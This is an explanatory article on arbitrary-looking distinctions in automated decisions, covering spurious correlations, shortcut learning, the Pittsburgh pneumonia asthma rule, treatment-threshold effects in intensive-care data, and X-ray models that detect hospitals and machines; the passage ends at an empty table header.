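# Arbitrary-looking distinctions in automated decisions: where they come from and how to explain and audit them

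## What an arbitrary-looking distinction is

Automated decision systems sort cases into categories. A system might approve or refuse a loan application, decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or rate a defendant's risk of reoffending as high or low. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a computer program derives the sorting rule from past cases with known outcomes. Sometimes a system treats two nearly identical cases differently because of a detail that people find irrelevant. Documented examples of such details include a round-number age, the machine that took an X-ray, a typing habit and a bookshelf.

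An arbitrary-looking distinction can be a mistake, but it can also reflect a real pattern whose cause nobody recorded, or an accident of training that would not have recurred if the system had been trained again. The decision alone does not show which explanation is correct.

### From features to a decision

A feature is a piece of input information, or a pattern computed from it, that a model uses to make a prediction. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model in common use, training gives each feature a weight, and the model adds everything up into a score:

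s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here the x's are the features, the w's their weights and b a constant. The score is on a scale that statisticians call log odds. If p is the probability that an applicant repays, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that, so s = ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.8 means odds of four to one and log odds of about 1.39; an even chance means log odds of zero. Solving for p gives the formula that turns a score back into a probability:

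p = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

A neural network performs a long series of calculations before this step, but for a yes-or-no question it often ends with the same formula.

To turn a probability of repayment into a decision, a lender needs a cut-off, the score at which approval changes to refusal. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, shows that a cut-off at 0.5 produces the fewest errors but is the best choice only if both kinds of error cost the same. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only applicants whose probability is above 0.8, because at 0.8 the expected gain equals the expected loss.

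### Two applicants at midnight

Suppose a lender approves a loan when its model gives a probability above 0.5. Two applicants have the same income, debts and payment record, but one applies just before midnight and the other just after. The model has a feature for applications after midnight, with a learned weight of −0.05. The first applicant has log odds of 0.02, a probability of about 0.505, and gets the loan. The second has log odds of −0.03, a probability of about 0.493, and is refused. In many places the law entitles her to reasons for the refusal, and the time she applied would seem a strange reason.

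Everyone who applies after midnight gets the same weight, but for most of them it doesn't change the decision. An applicant's log odds might drop from 2 to 1.95, which lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.875, still far above the cut-off. Only people whose probability would otherwise lie between 0.5 and about 0.512 are refused a loan because they applied after midnight.

The refused applicant could be complaining about the sharpness of the line. A difference of little more than one percentage point in an estimate decided whether the applicant got a loan. Removing the clock from the model wouldn't resolve this complaint, because two other applicants a few euros of income apart would then fall on either side of the line. Barocas and his co-authors give the example of a rule that puts everyone with a body mass index above 30 at risk of diabetes, which separates a person at 29.9 from one at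 30.1. Moving the cut-off shifts the problem to other people, but a lender can soften it, for instance by letting the interest rate rise gradually as the score falls.

Or she could be complaining that there is no warrant for using the time of day in a credit decision. A gradual interest rate would not answer this complaint, since everyone who applied after midnight would now pay slightly more. A reason for using the feature might answer it, such as evidence that these applicants default more often, although people could dispute whether that is reason enough.

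Finally, she could complain that the weight depends on chance. If few people in the training data applied after midnight, a different random sample of past loans could have produced a weight of +0.02 instead of −0.05, and she would have gotten the loan. With a neural network, a different random starting point for training can also change the result. When models with nearly equal accuracy give different predictions for the same person, researchers call it predictive multiplicity. She could make the same complaint if the feature were income, which hardly anyone considers irrelevant.

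### How an unwarranted feature gets its weight

In statistics, a spurious correlation is an association without a causal link, due to chance or to some third factor. Machine learning researchers use the term more loosely, for an association that holds in the training data but that they judge unfit to base the decision on. The looser sense is the one that matters for automated decisions, and formal definitions do not fully capture it. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, counts an attribute as spuriously correlated with a label if knowing the attribute changes the label's probability in the training data. Taken literally, that covers the correlation of income with repayment as well as that of midnight with repayment, so somebody still has to judge which is unfit to base the decision on. *UNMASK* also cautions that a trained model may rely on only some of the correlations in its data,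 so finding one in the data does not prove that the model uses it.

Confounding occurs when a third factor produces or distorts the association between two others. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and night-time brightness, which are both driven by the phase of the moon. A model that predicted the tides from night-time brightness would do reasonably well, even though changing the brightness would not change the tides.

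A proxy is a feature that predicts because it stands in for something not directly recorded. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visiting pinterest.com, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States at the time of writing. Many such features together can reveal far more than any one of them. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 400 unrelated features. The best guess of a person's group is right about 52% of the time using one feature and about 84% of the time using all 400. Deleting the "sex" column from a dataset can therefore leave information about sex in the other columns.

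A shortcut is a feature that predicts well in training and in ordinary testing but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) discusses the stock example, an image classifier that identifies cows by the grass under them and fails on a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that training minimises the average error over the examples, a calculation with no term for whether a feature is sensible. If grass is easier to pick up than the shape of a cow and predicts the label nearly as well, the classifier learns to rely on grass.

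A distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, can expose a shortcut. Suppose that in the lender's old records, the only people who applied after midnight were callers to an emergency cash line. Then the lender launches a phone app, and most applicants at that hour are now people coming home from a late shift. The weight of −0.05 still reflects the emergency callers, who now make up only a small share of after-midnight applicants.

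### Four senses of "spurious"

The formal definitions leave the judging to people, so it helps to know how people judge. Bell and Wang read 65 machine learning papers on spurious correlations, 49 from a random sample and 16 added because they are often cited, and sorted researchers' reasons for rejecting a correlation into four kinds. Under relevance, a model should use only what belongs to the task, and under generalizability, only what will still hold in new data. Under human-likeness, it should use what a person would use for the same task, and under harmfulness, it should avoid correlations that do social or ethical damage.

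A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so words such as "gay" and "lesbian" have a stable association with toxic comments and pass on generalizability. But a moderation filter that uses them will flag harmless posts in which people describe themselves, so they fail on harmfulness. Night-time brightness passes on generalizability as a predictor of tides, although it is spurious in the textbook sense. Relevance can be hard to judge even in a single photograph. Bell and Wang give the example of a picture from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, in which a person holds up a tench. The only correct label is "tench", so the angler counts as background, though a human viewer would probably say that the picture is about the angler.

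The midnight feature also gets mixed results. It fails on relevance for anyone who thinks creditworthiness consists of income, debts and payment record. It passes on generalizability if late applicants keep defaulting more often next year. It probably fails on human-likeness, since few loan officers would consider the time of an application. Its harmfulness depends on who applies at that hour. If they are mostly nurses and cleaners coming off shift, even an accurate weight penalises them for their working hours.

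Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and mostly reflects what developers or users expect of the model. This seems right as a description of how researchers use the word, and Bell and Wang show that each test requires a further choice before anyone can apply it. For example, no correlation holds in every conceivable population, so "generalizable" means little until someone specifies the population. Whether the correlation holds in that population is then a matter of fact, and a developer can be wrong about it. People have more room to disagree reasonably about relevance and harm, even when they agree on the facts.

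### Clever Hans and the limits of held-out testing

The best-known case of right answers from a wrong source is a horse called Hans, which a retired German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to read, count and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission that included a veterinarian and a circus manager looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew the number, and in 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests where he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 where he could not.

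Questioners, including von Osten, were cueing the horse with involuntary head movements. They bent slightly forward after putting the problem, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads slightly upward when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Von Osten had run his own control tests, and the results had supported his theory that the horse could hear unspoken questions. He had also supplied an earlier set of blinders that were too small, and in more than a third of the tests with them Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had peered round the edge. Hans answered 72% of those doubtful cases correctly, so anyone who counted them as "not seen" would have wrongly concluded that he could answer without seeing the questioner.

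Ordinary testing in machine learning has much the same weakness as testing Clever Hans with von Osten present. Developers usually split their data at random, train the model on the larger part and measure its accuracy on the rest, the held-out data. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a cue, because a random split puts the cue into both parts. If the cue matches the correct label in 99% of all the data, a model that uses only the cue will score about 99% on the held-out part, and collecting more test cases from the same source will only make that figure more precise. If the match is perfect, the held-out part contains no case on which the cue and the intended rule give different answers.

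Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had used location. Nothing in the training data indicated that it should use shape instead, and the first test could not have revealed the problem because both rules give the same answers on those pictures.

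A test that breaks the pairing can tell them apart. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies such a test to robots that follow language instructions. In training, each task usually appears with an irrelevant visual cue. In the shifted test, the researchers pair the cue with a different task. The shortcut rate is the percentage of these crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training instead of the one in the instruction.

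The two kinds of test can give very different results on real data. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news in which all the real articles came from one newswire. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. After Verma removed the name, the topic labels and thousands of duplicate articles, a simple word-based classifier's held-out F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words still left an F1 of 0.926, because the newswire's house style was spread over the whole text. Verma then tested this classifier and two others trained on the same collection on an independent set of fact-checked claims. Given one true and one false item, they ranked the pair correctly only 54 to 57% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.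 The near-perfect held-out scores gave no indication of this drop. Some of it may come from the format, since the second set contains short claims instead of whole articles, and the audit is a preprint by a single researcher.

Verma's last test and Pfungst's number cards could both be used without knowing the cue beforehand. The cards showed that Hans depended on the questioner, but Pfungst needed the blinders, and then close observation of von Osten, to find the movement of the head.

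## Pneumonia: asthma as protection and jumps at round numbers

In the mid-1990s a computer program in Pittsburgh produced the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The rule was accurate for the hospitals in the data, although it looked like a mistake because doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Testing it on held-out data would therefore not have revealed a problem. The danger came from how the researchers wanted to use the predictions.

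### The asthma rule

The researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) put the average cost of hospital care at 18 to 28 times that of home care. The plan was to predict each patient's probability of death, admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

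*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the larger of the project's two datasets, which covers 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. Clinical experts chose 46 features, such as age, blood pressure and X-ray findings. The team trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

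One of the eight was a program that wrote if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that a patient with a systolic blood pressure below 60 is at high risk. Most such rules were unremarkable. But *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the datasets, the program also learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

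Rich Caruana, who had trained the project's neural network, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatic patients watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals tend to admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This early attention works so well that they die less often than patients without asthma.

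The doctors considered this explanation probable, but the larger dataset could not confirm it because none of its 46 features records patients' treatment. Admission decisions may also have contributed, since the dataset includes only patients admitted to hospital. If doctors admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but sent home equally mild cases without asthma, the asthmatic patients in the data would have been less ill to begin with, at least in ways the 46 features miss. In either case, the pattern is real and its cause was not recorded.

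The neural network had the highest AUC, a common measure of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who died higher than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing gives 0.5. The network reached 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and its lead was about 0.02 on the larger dataset of 14,199 patients. Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the intended use, the share of deaths among the patients whom a model classed as survivors. All eight models came within one percentage point of each other on that measure, so the project had little accuracy to lose on the larger dataset by choosing a simpler model.

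The team decided not to use the network on patients and went ahead with logistic regression, because nobody could list what else the network had learned besides the asthma pattern. Since the rule program had found that pattern, the network had surely found it too. Caruana and colleagues list several ways to repair that one problem, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. But other patterns could have been harmful too. In their hypothetical example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have classed them as safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

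### How treatment can reverse the order of two groups

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that asthma doubles a pneumonia patient's risk of death wherever the patient is treated. Compared with staying at home, treatment on an ordinary ward cuts every patient's risk by a quarter, and intensive care cuts it by three quarters. Doctors send 90% of asthmatic patients but only 10% of other patients to intensive care, and they send the rest to the ward.

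| Risk of death | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 24% | 12% |
| On an ordinary ward | 18% | 9% |
| In intensive care | 6% | 3% |
| In the hospital's records | 7.2% | 8.4% |

The last row is a weighted average. For asthmatic patients it is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 18% = 7.2%, and for the others 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 9% = 8.4%. Asthma doubles the risk under every treatment but appears to lower the risk in records that mix the treatments, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. A logistic regression trained on these records with asthma as its only feature would give asthma a weight of about −0.17.

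The model's predictions would also be accurate for new patients from the same hospital, because doctors would treat them in the same way. But if the hospital started sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, asthmatic patients would lose that treatment. The model predicts 72 deaths among 1,000 of them, a risk of 7.2%, but 240 would die at home. Using the model would cause this distribution shift by taking away the treatment that had made its predictions accurate.

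### Additive models

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still open to inspection. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve. Their version also allows for pairs of features that act together:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death. The function g turns that probability into log odds. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which a heat map can show. If every fⱼ is a straight line and there are no pair terms, the formula is ordinary logistic regression.

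To build the curves, the training program adds up many small decision trees. A tree for age might split patients at 67 and add slightly more to the score on one side than on the other. The program repeats the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, averages the results, and uses the spread among them to calculate error bars. It looks for pairs of features only after fitting the 46 single curves. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. One of the ten pairs is age and cancer. Among patients with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest, while among the rest it rises with age.

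Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a positive value raises the risk and a negative value lowers it. With a baseline rate of 10%, the constant is about −2.2. Being under 50 contributes about −0.27 and being 86 about +0.35. If a patient's other terms sum to zero, the risk is about 8% for someone under 50 and about 14% for someone aged 86.

Being easy to inspect did not make the additive model less accurate here. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees, and 0.854 for the additive model without pairs and 0.858 with them. These gaps are too small to show that additive models predict better in general. Their advantage is that the curves are the model itself, whereas a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training.

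### Reading and repairing the curves

The asthma curve has only two points, yes and no, and "yes" is lower. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) fitted additive models to the same pneumonia data and found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death. They found similar reductions for chronic lung disease (18%) and a history of chest pain (more than 30%). Nobody noticed these two in the 1990s because the rule program had not produced rules about them, so the worry about what else the neural network might have learned looks reasonable in hindsight. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these reductions too, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the curves.

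Other odd shapes came from record-keeping. The heart-rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contain no heart rates in that range. The company that compiled the database had recorded every value that was normal or missing from the chart as zero, which for heart rate applied to 91% of patients. The flat stretch is therefore not evidence about the effect of heart rate on risk.

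An editor can repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Setting it to zero is easier, but it treats asthmatic patients as average. In the invented example, the right weight for patients at home is about +0.84, so moving from −0.17 to zero corrects only a small part of the error. The hospital's records include nobody who stayed at home, so a doctor has to estimate the right weight from other knowledge.

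Caruana advises against the seemingly simpler fix of deleting the asthma column and retraining. The reason is unusually clear in the pneumonia data, where other columns reveal who has asthma. One of the 46 features counts how many of ten listed diseases, including asthma, a patient has, and the other nine diseases each have their own column. A patient whose count is one higher than the sum of those nine columns must have asthma. Suppose a logistic regression gives asthma a weight of −0.2. After the column is deleted, retraining can lower the count's weight by 0.2 and raise the weight of each of the other nine diseases by 0.2, which leaves every patient's score unchanged.

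Correlations between features are usually less exact than this, but wheezing or chronic lung disease could still carry part of the effect. Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing a feature and retraining changes the curves of features correlated with it. If asthma stays in during training, most of the effect appears in its own curve, where an editor can find it. The other curves still need checking, which gets harder as models grow. For a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their model had more than 4,000 terms, and they examined individual predictions instead of reading every curve.

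### The jumps at 67 and 86

Risk is flat up to age 50, rises slowly until 66 and then quickly, and levels off in the late eighties. It also makes small jumps at 67 and 86, so a patient who has just turned 67 gets a noticeably higher score than an otherwise identical patient of 66.

Caruana and colleagues suggest possible explanations for both jumps. Many Americans in these data would have retired at about 65, which may have changed how active they were, what insurance they had and how soon they went to a doctor. Seeing a doctor soon matters because pneumonia responds well to antibiotics if treatment starts early. The second jump may have arisen because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, consciously or not. It may also be an artefact, since the error bars are wider from 86 upwards than around 67, where they are fairly narrow.

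The curve also drops after age 100, which they suspect is due to mild overfitting, meaning that the model has fitted chance details of its training data. Very few patients were over 95, and the error bars are wide enough that the true risk could be constant. They suggest training on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 reappears.

Such jumps are visible in some types of model but not others. A tree splits patients at a specific value, so a sum of trees can represent a sudden change. Splines, the smooth curves commonly used in additive models, blur it. When Caruana and colleagues fitted splines to the same patients, the age curve lost most of its detail and the model was about as accurate as logistic regression. They take this as a sign that much of the detail is real, although it doesn't show that any particular jump is real.

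Steps can also come from how the data were prepared. For the logistic regression of the 1990s, experts had divided age into ranges such as 64–68 and 69–72. If a model receives only these ranges, its predicted risk can change with age only at their edges, however the patients' actual risk changes. The additive model used age in years, so its jumps come from something else.

### How a treatment threshold becomes a step

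Lengerich and colleagues propose that such jumps can come from the round numbers doctors use to decide on treatment. APACHE II and SOFA, two common scores for how ill an intensive-care patient is, both have a threshold at 3.5 mg/dL of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Treatment may change abruptly at 3.5, even though there is no biological reason for the body to change abruptly there.

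If q(x) is the share of patients with test result x who receive a treatment, the risk in the records is a mixture:

recorded risk(x) = q(x) · treated risk(x) + (1 − q(x)) · untreated risk(x)

Consider a hypothetical blood test with results from 0 to 10. Without treatment, a patient's risk of death is 2% times the result. With treatment, it is 8% at every level, because the treatment works but has dangers of its own. The risks are equal at 4, so doctors should treat patients above 4. If they start treatment at 5 instead because it is easier to remember, patients between 4 and 5 miss treatment that would have lowered their risk. Recorded risk then climbs to almost 10% just below 5 and drops to 8% at 5, so a tree-based model trained on these records learns that a patient at 5.0 is safer than a patient at 4.9.

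With a threshold of 3, which is too low, risk would jump from 6% to 8% where treatment starts. With a threshold of 4, risk would rise and then flatten out, with no step.

Doctors may also follow a threshold loosely. If the share of treated patients grows evenly from none at 3 to all at 7, recorded risk is 8% at 4, 9% at 5 and 6, and 8% at 7, so the curve has a hump instead of a step. Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight cases, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with strict or loose adherence to a threshold. The oddities in the resulting curves were either jumps or reversals, in which risk falls as the patient's condition worsens.

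Their test for a jump compares the model's curve f with a second version f̃, which replaces the step at a threshold tⱼ with a straight line between the neighbouring thresholds:

f̃(x) = yⱼ₋₁ + (yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ₋₁) · (x − tⱼ₋₁)/(tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ₋₁)

The y's are the heights of the curve at those thresholds. The test statistic is the difference in log-likelihood, that is, in how probable each version makes the deaths and survivals that occurred:

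T = log P(Y | X, f) − log P(Y | X, f̃)

A positive T favours the step. If f was trained on the same patients, we should expect it to have some advantage even where the true risk is smooth, so it matters how T varies when f is retrained on resampled patients. To find reversals, the researchers look for points where a curve's slope changes sign. They keep the peaks and ignore the valleys, because a valley usually marks a healthy range with higher risk on both sides.

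### What the intensive-care records show

In the pneumonia data, mortality rises steeply as blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that the kidneys remove, goes from 30 to 40 mg/dL, and then stays level up to 80. The change at 40 is sharper for men than for women. Risk also jumps when systolic blood pressure falls below 80. Patients with creatinine above 5 die less often than those with somewhat lower values.

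To follow such patterns over time, Lengerich and colleagues used three successive versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They say the database spans three decades. The versions contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations.

Two of the patterns faded across the three versions. In the oldest, risk rose sharply between urea levels of 20 and 35 and then stayed flat up to 100, while in the newest, urea makes little difference. The jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out, but all three versions show a rise at 80. Researchers have also tested experimentally whether doctors themselves have a bias at age 80.

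The reversal for sodium persisted throughout. The healthy range is 135 to 145 mEq/L, and risk rises on both sides of it, as expected. But risk begins to fall at 150, and patients above 155 are less likely to die than patients at 145. In the newest version, which also records treatments, more patients receive water and electrolytes from about 150, a common threshold for moderate sodium excess.

The creatinine reversal is stronger in the newest version of the study, where the most dangerous range is 3 to 5 mg/dL and patients with much higher values do better. The use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, increases sharply at 3 and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the treatment works and could help more patients at lower levels. An earlier version, *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues,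 2022), linked the pattern to 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States. The main text of the 2025 article omits that estimate, which is hard to rely on without its derivation.

### How far the inference holds

The first explanation to rule out for these jumps is chance. Trees always produce steps, and where there are few patients, a step can depend on a handful of deaths. Error bars help, as does checking whether a jump recurs, which gives more support to the rise at 80 than to the jump at 86. The jumps also fall at different ages in the two groups of patients. Lengerich and colleagues report none at 67 or 86 in the intensive-care data, so if retirement explains the jump at 67, its effect was less visible there. However, the patients and the period were different, so this comparison is weak evidence.

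The way data is recorded can also make a gradual change look like a threshold. The pneumonia database treated urea levels up to 29 as normal and stored them as zero, so the sudden rise in risk after 30 may be part of a gradual rise that began at lower levels. This cannot explain the plateau after 40. It also cannot explain the jump in risk at a blood pressure of 80, because the database kept actual blood pressures up to 90.

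Treatment records strengthen the case considerably because they show the change in treatment at a sodium level of 150, while a dip in the curve there is only compatible with one. The records show how many patients received a treatment at each level, but not whether the treatment caused the fall in deaths. For example, someone on long-term dialysis can have a very high creatinine level and be stable, whereas a level of 4 in someone whose kidneys worked last week is an emergency. If most of the highest values belong to patients on long-term dialysis, risk would fall there even if renal replacement therapy in intensive care had no effect.

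A drop in risk at a threshold suggests that treatment helps patients near that point, but it doesn't prove that doctors should lower the threshold. That decision also depends on side effects, staff and equipment. Lengerich and colleagues leave costs and benefits to future work, and they say that establishing cause will require prospective studies, which follow patients forward from a planned start. They present the method as a way to find parts of medical practice worth re-examining, and the evidence supports that use.

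### Predicting deaths and deciding who needs care

Caruana observes that an insurer setting aside money for next year's pneumonia patients would want to keep the asthma rule. Asthmatic patients will still receive fast and intensive care, and a forecast that ignores the effect of that care will be less accurate. The same rule is wrong for a doctor deciding whom to admit.

The insurer needs the risk under current care. The doctor needs a difference:

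benefit of admission = risk of death at home − risk of death in hospital

In the invented example, this is 24 − 7.2 = 16.8 percentage points for patients with asthma and 12 − 8.4 = 3.6 for the others. A model trained on hospital records estimates only the second term in each subtraction, 7.2 and 8.4. If beds go to the patients with the highest recorded risk, those without asthma get them first, although they have much less to gain.

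The Pittsburgh researchers knew about the gap. Ambrosino and colleagues wrote that a model trained on these data had actually learned to predict the risk of death among inpatients. Cooper and colleagues stated the assumption that would make such a model useful for admissions: a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. This is plausible for a healthy 22-year-old, but it fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital treatment.

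Better data narrow the gap but don't close it. The project's second dataset covered 2,287 patients, some of them outpatients, and Cooper and colleagues used it to predict a wider set of bad outcomes, including admission to intensive care for respiratory failure or shock. An asthmatic patient whom intensive care rescued from respiratory failure would count as a bad outcome instead of a success, but one admitted as a precaution would not. In *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*, Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014) counted how many patients sent home from emergency departments in Utah entered hospital within seven days or died within 30. That is close to what an admitting doctor wants to know, but it covers only people whom a doctor had already judged fit to go home.

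Risk scores guide admissions today. According to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia Who Received Ceftriaxone*, American guidelines prefer the Pneumonia Severity Index, which recommends home treatment for the two lowest of its five risk classes. The index predicts death within 30 days. Its developers derived it from data on 14,199 inpatients, then checked it in two further studies. With any such score, as with the asthma rule, we should ask whether a patient's risk is low without treatment or because of it.

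A direct test would be to assign patients at random to home or hospital, but Cooper and colleagues considered this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested instead choosing at random which doctors see the model's predictions. If those doctors sent more patients home and their patients did at least as well as the other doctors' patients, that would be evidence for using the model.

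## X-rays: models that read the hospital and the machine

In 2024 three researchers at Dartmouth Health, a New Hampshire hospital group, reported that neural networks could predict better than chance from a knee X-ray whether a person drank beer or ate refried beans, although nobody thinks either habit shows in a knee. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, asthma had its own column, which a doctor could find and question. A network that reads X-rays computes its own features from the pixels, and some of them can describe the hospital or the machine instead of the patient.

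### Beer, beans and knees

Peter Schilling, Brandon Hill and Frances Koback combined knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, with the patients' answers to dietary surveys. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* puts the number of X-rays at more than 25,000, while Ocean State Media's *Dartmouth Study Shows AI Could Be ‘Double-Edged Sword’ in Medical Research* puts it at 5,000, which may be the number of patients. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the team used ResNet18, a simple convolutional neural network. Such networks find small local patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The model's AUC, the share of pairs it ranked correctly, was 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer.

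Differences between clinics could alone produce numbers like these. Suppose two clinics supply the same number of X-rays, and 63% of patients at one eat refried beans, compared with 37% at the other. A network that identified the clinic from each X-ray and predicted bean-eating from that alone would have an AUC of 0.63, counting ties as half.

In an earlier experiment on the same dataset, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained ResNet18 to name the clinical centre that had produced an X-ray, and it was right more than 95% of the time. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed significantly between centres. For the later study, ZME Science gives accuracies of 98.2% for the clinical site, 98.7% for sex and 92.1% for race, but it also calls the two AUCs accuracies, so these three figures may not be accuracies either. The networks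 could also identify the X-ray machine's manufacturer and the year of the image.

Schilling and his colleagues say that the predictions are not due to chance and are not a discovery about beans. They also caution that a network's ability to detect the site or the year does not show that it used this information to predict beer drinking. Ocean State Media reports that the networks did use such variables, which is plausible but doesn't follow from the detection tests. Some of the signal may also come from anatomy. Men's knees are larger on average, so if the men in the sample drank more beer, a network could predict beer drinking from real features of the bone. Measuring the AUC among patients of the same sex, from the same centre and machine, would show how much signal remains.

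The study's main lesson is for medical research. The beer result shows that a network can predict a disease from a scan even if the disease leaves no trace in the scanned body part. Schilling accepts that a bank may block a suspicious card payment without knowing why the model flagged it, but he wants more caution when treating patients.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a hospital cue can add to a diagnostic model's score. They trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept 3,807 X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana as an outside test. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0%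 in Indiana.

The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. The first figure is inflated, which explains most of the gap. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the training hospitals' images with a pneumonia label but only 20% of those without one, so the hospital alone is a strong predictor of the label. Zech and colleagues calculated that sorting the images by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, where this sorting doesn't help, the network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, both below its result in Indiana.

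The gap looks larger when counted in patients. Zech and colleagues set the cut-off for each test so that the network caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. The network then correctly cleared 71% of the images without pneumonia in the mixed set from the two training hospitals, but 23% of those from Indiana.

Networks trained at only one of the hospitals also did worse at the other. The AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the NIH network. Other differences in patients, machines or labels must have caused these drops, because a cue that identifies the hospital is the same for every image in a single hospital's training data and so cannot explain them.

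Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. To find which parts of an image revealed the hospital, they divided NIH images into a grid of 49 regions. On average, 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners contributed especially strongly, and in some images the network had detected a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. Maps of which regions influence a network can mislead, but the accuracy figures do not depend on them.

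At Mount Sinai, a network also distinguished portable X-rays taken in the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so air appeared white.

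The drop in Indiana could still have had other causes. Most Mount Sinai images showed inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department, whereas Indiana's were all of outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility. Zech and colleagues therefore assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, with half of each group from each training hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

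| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
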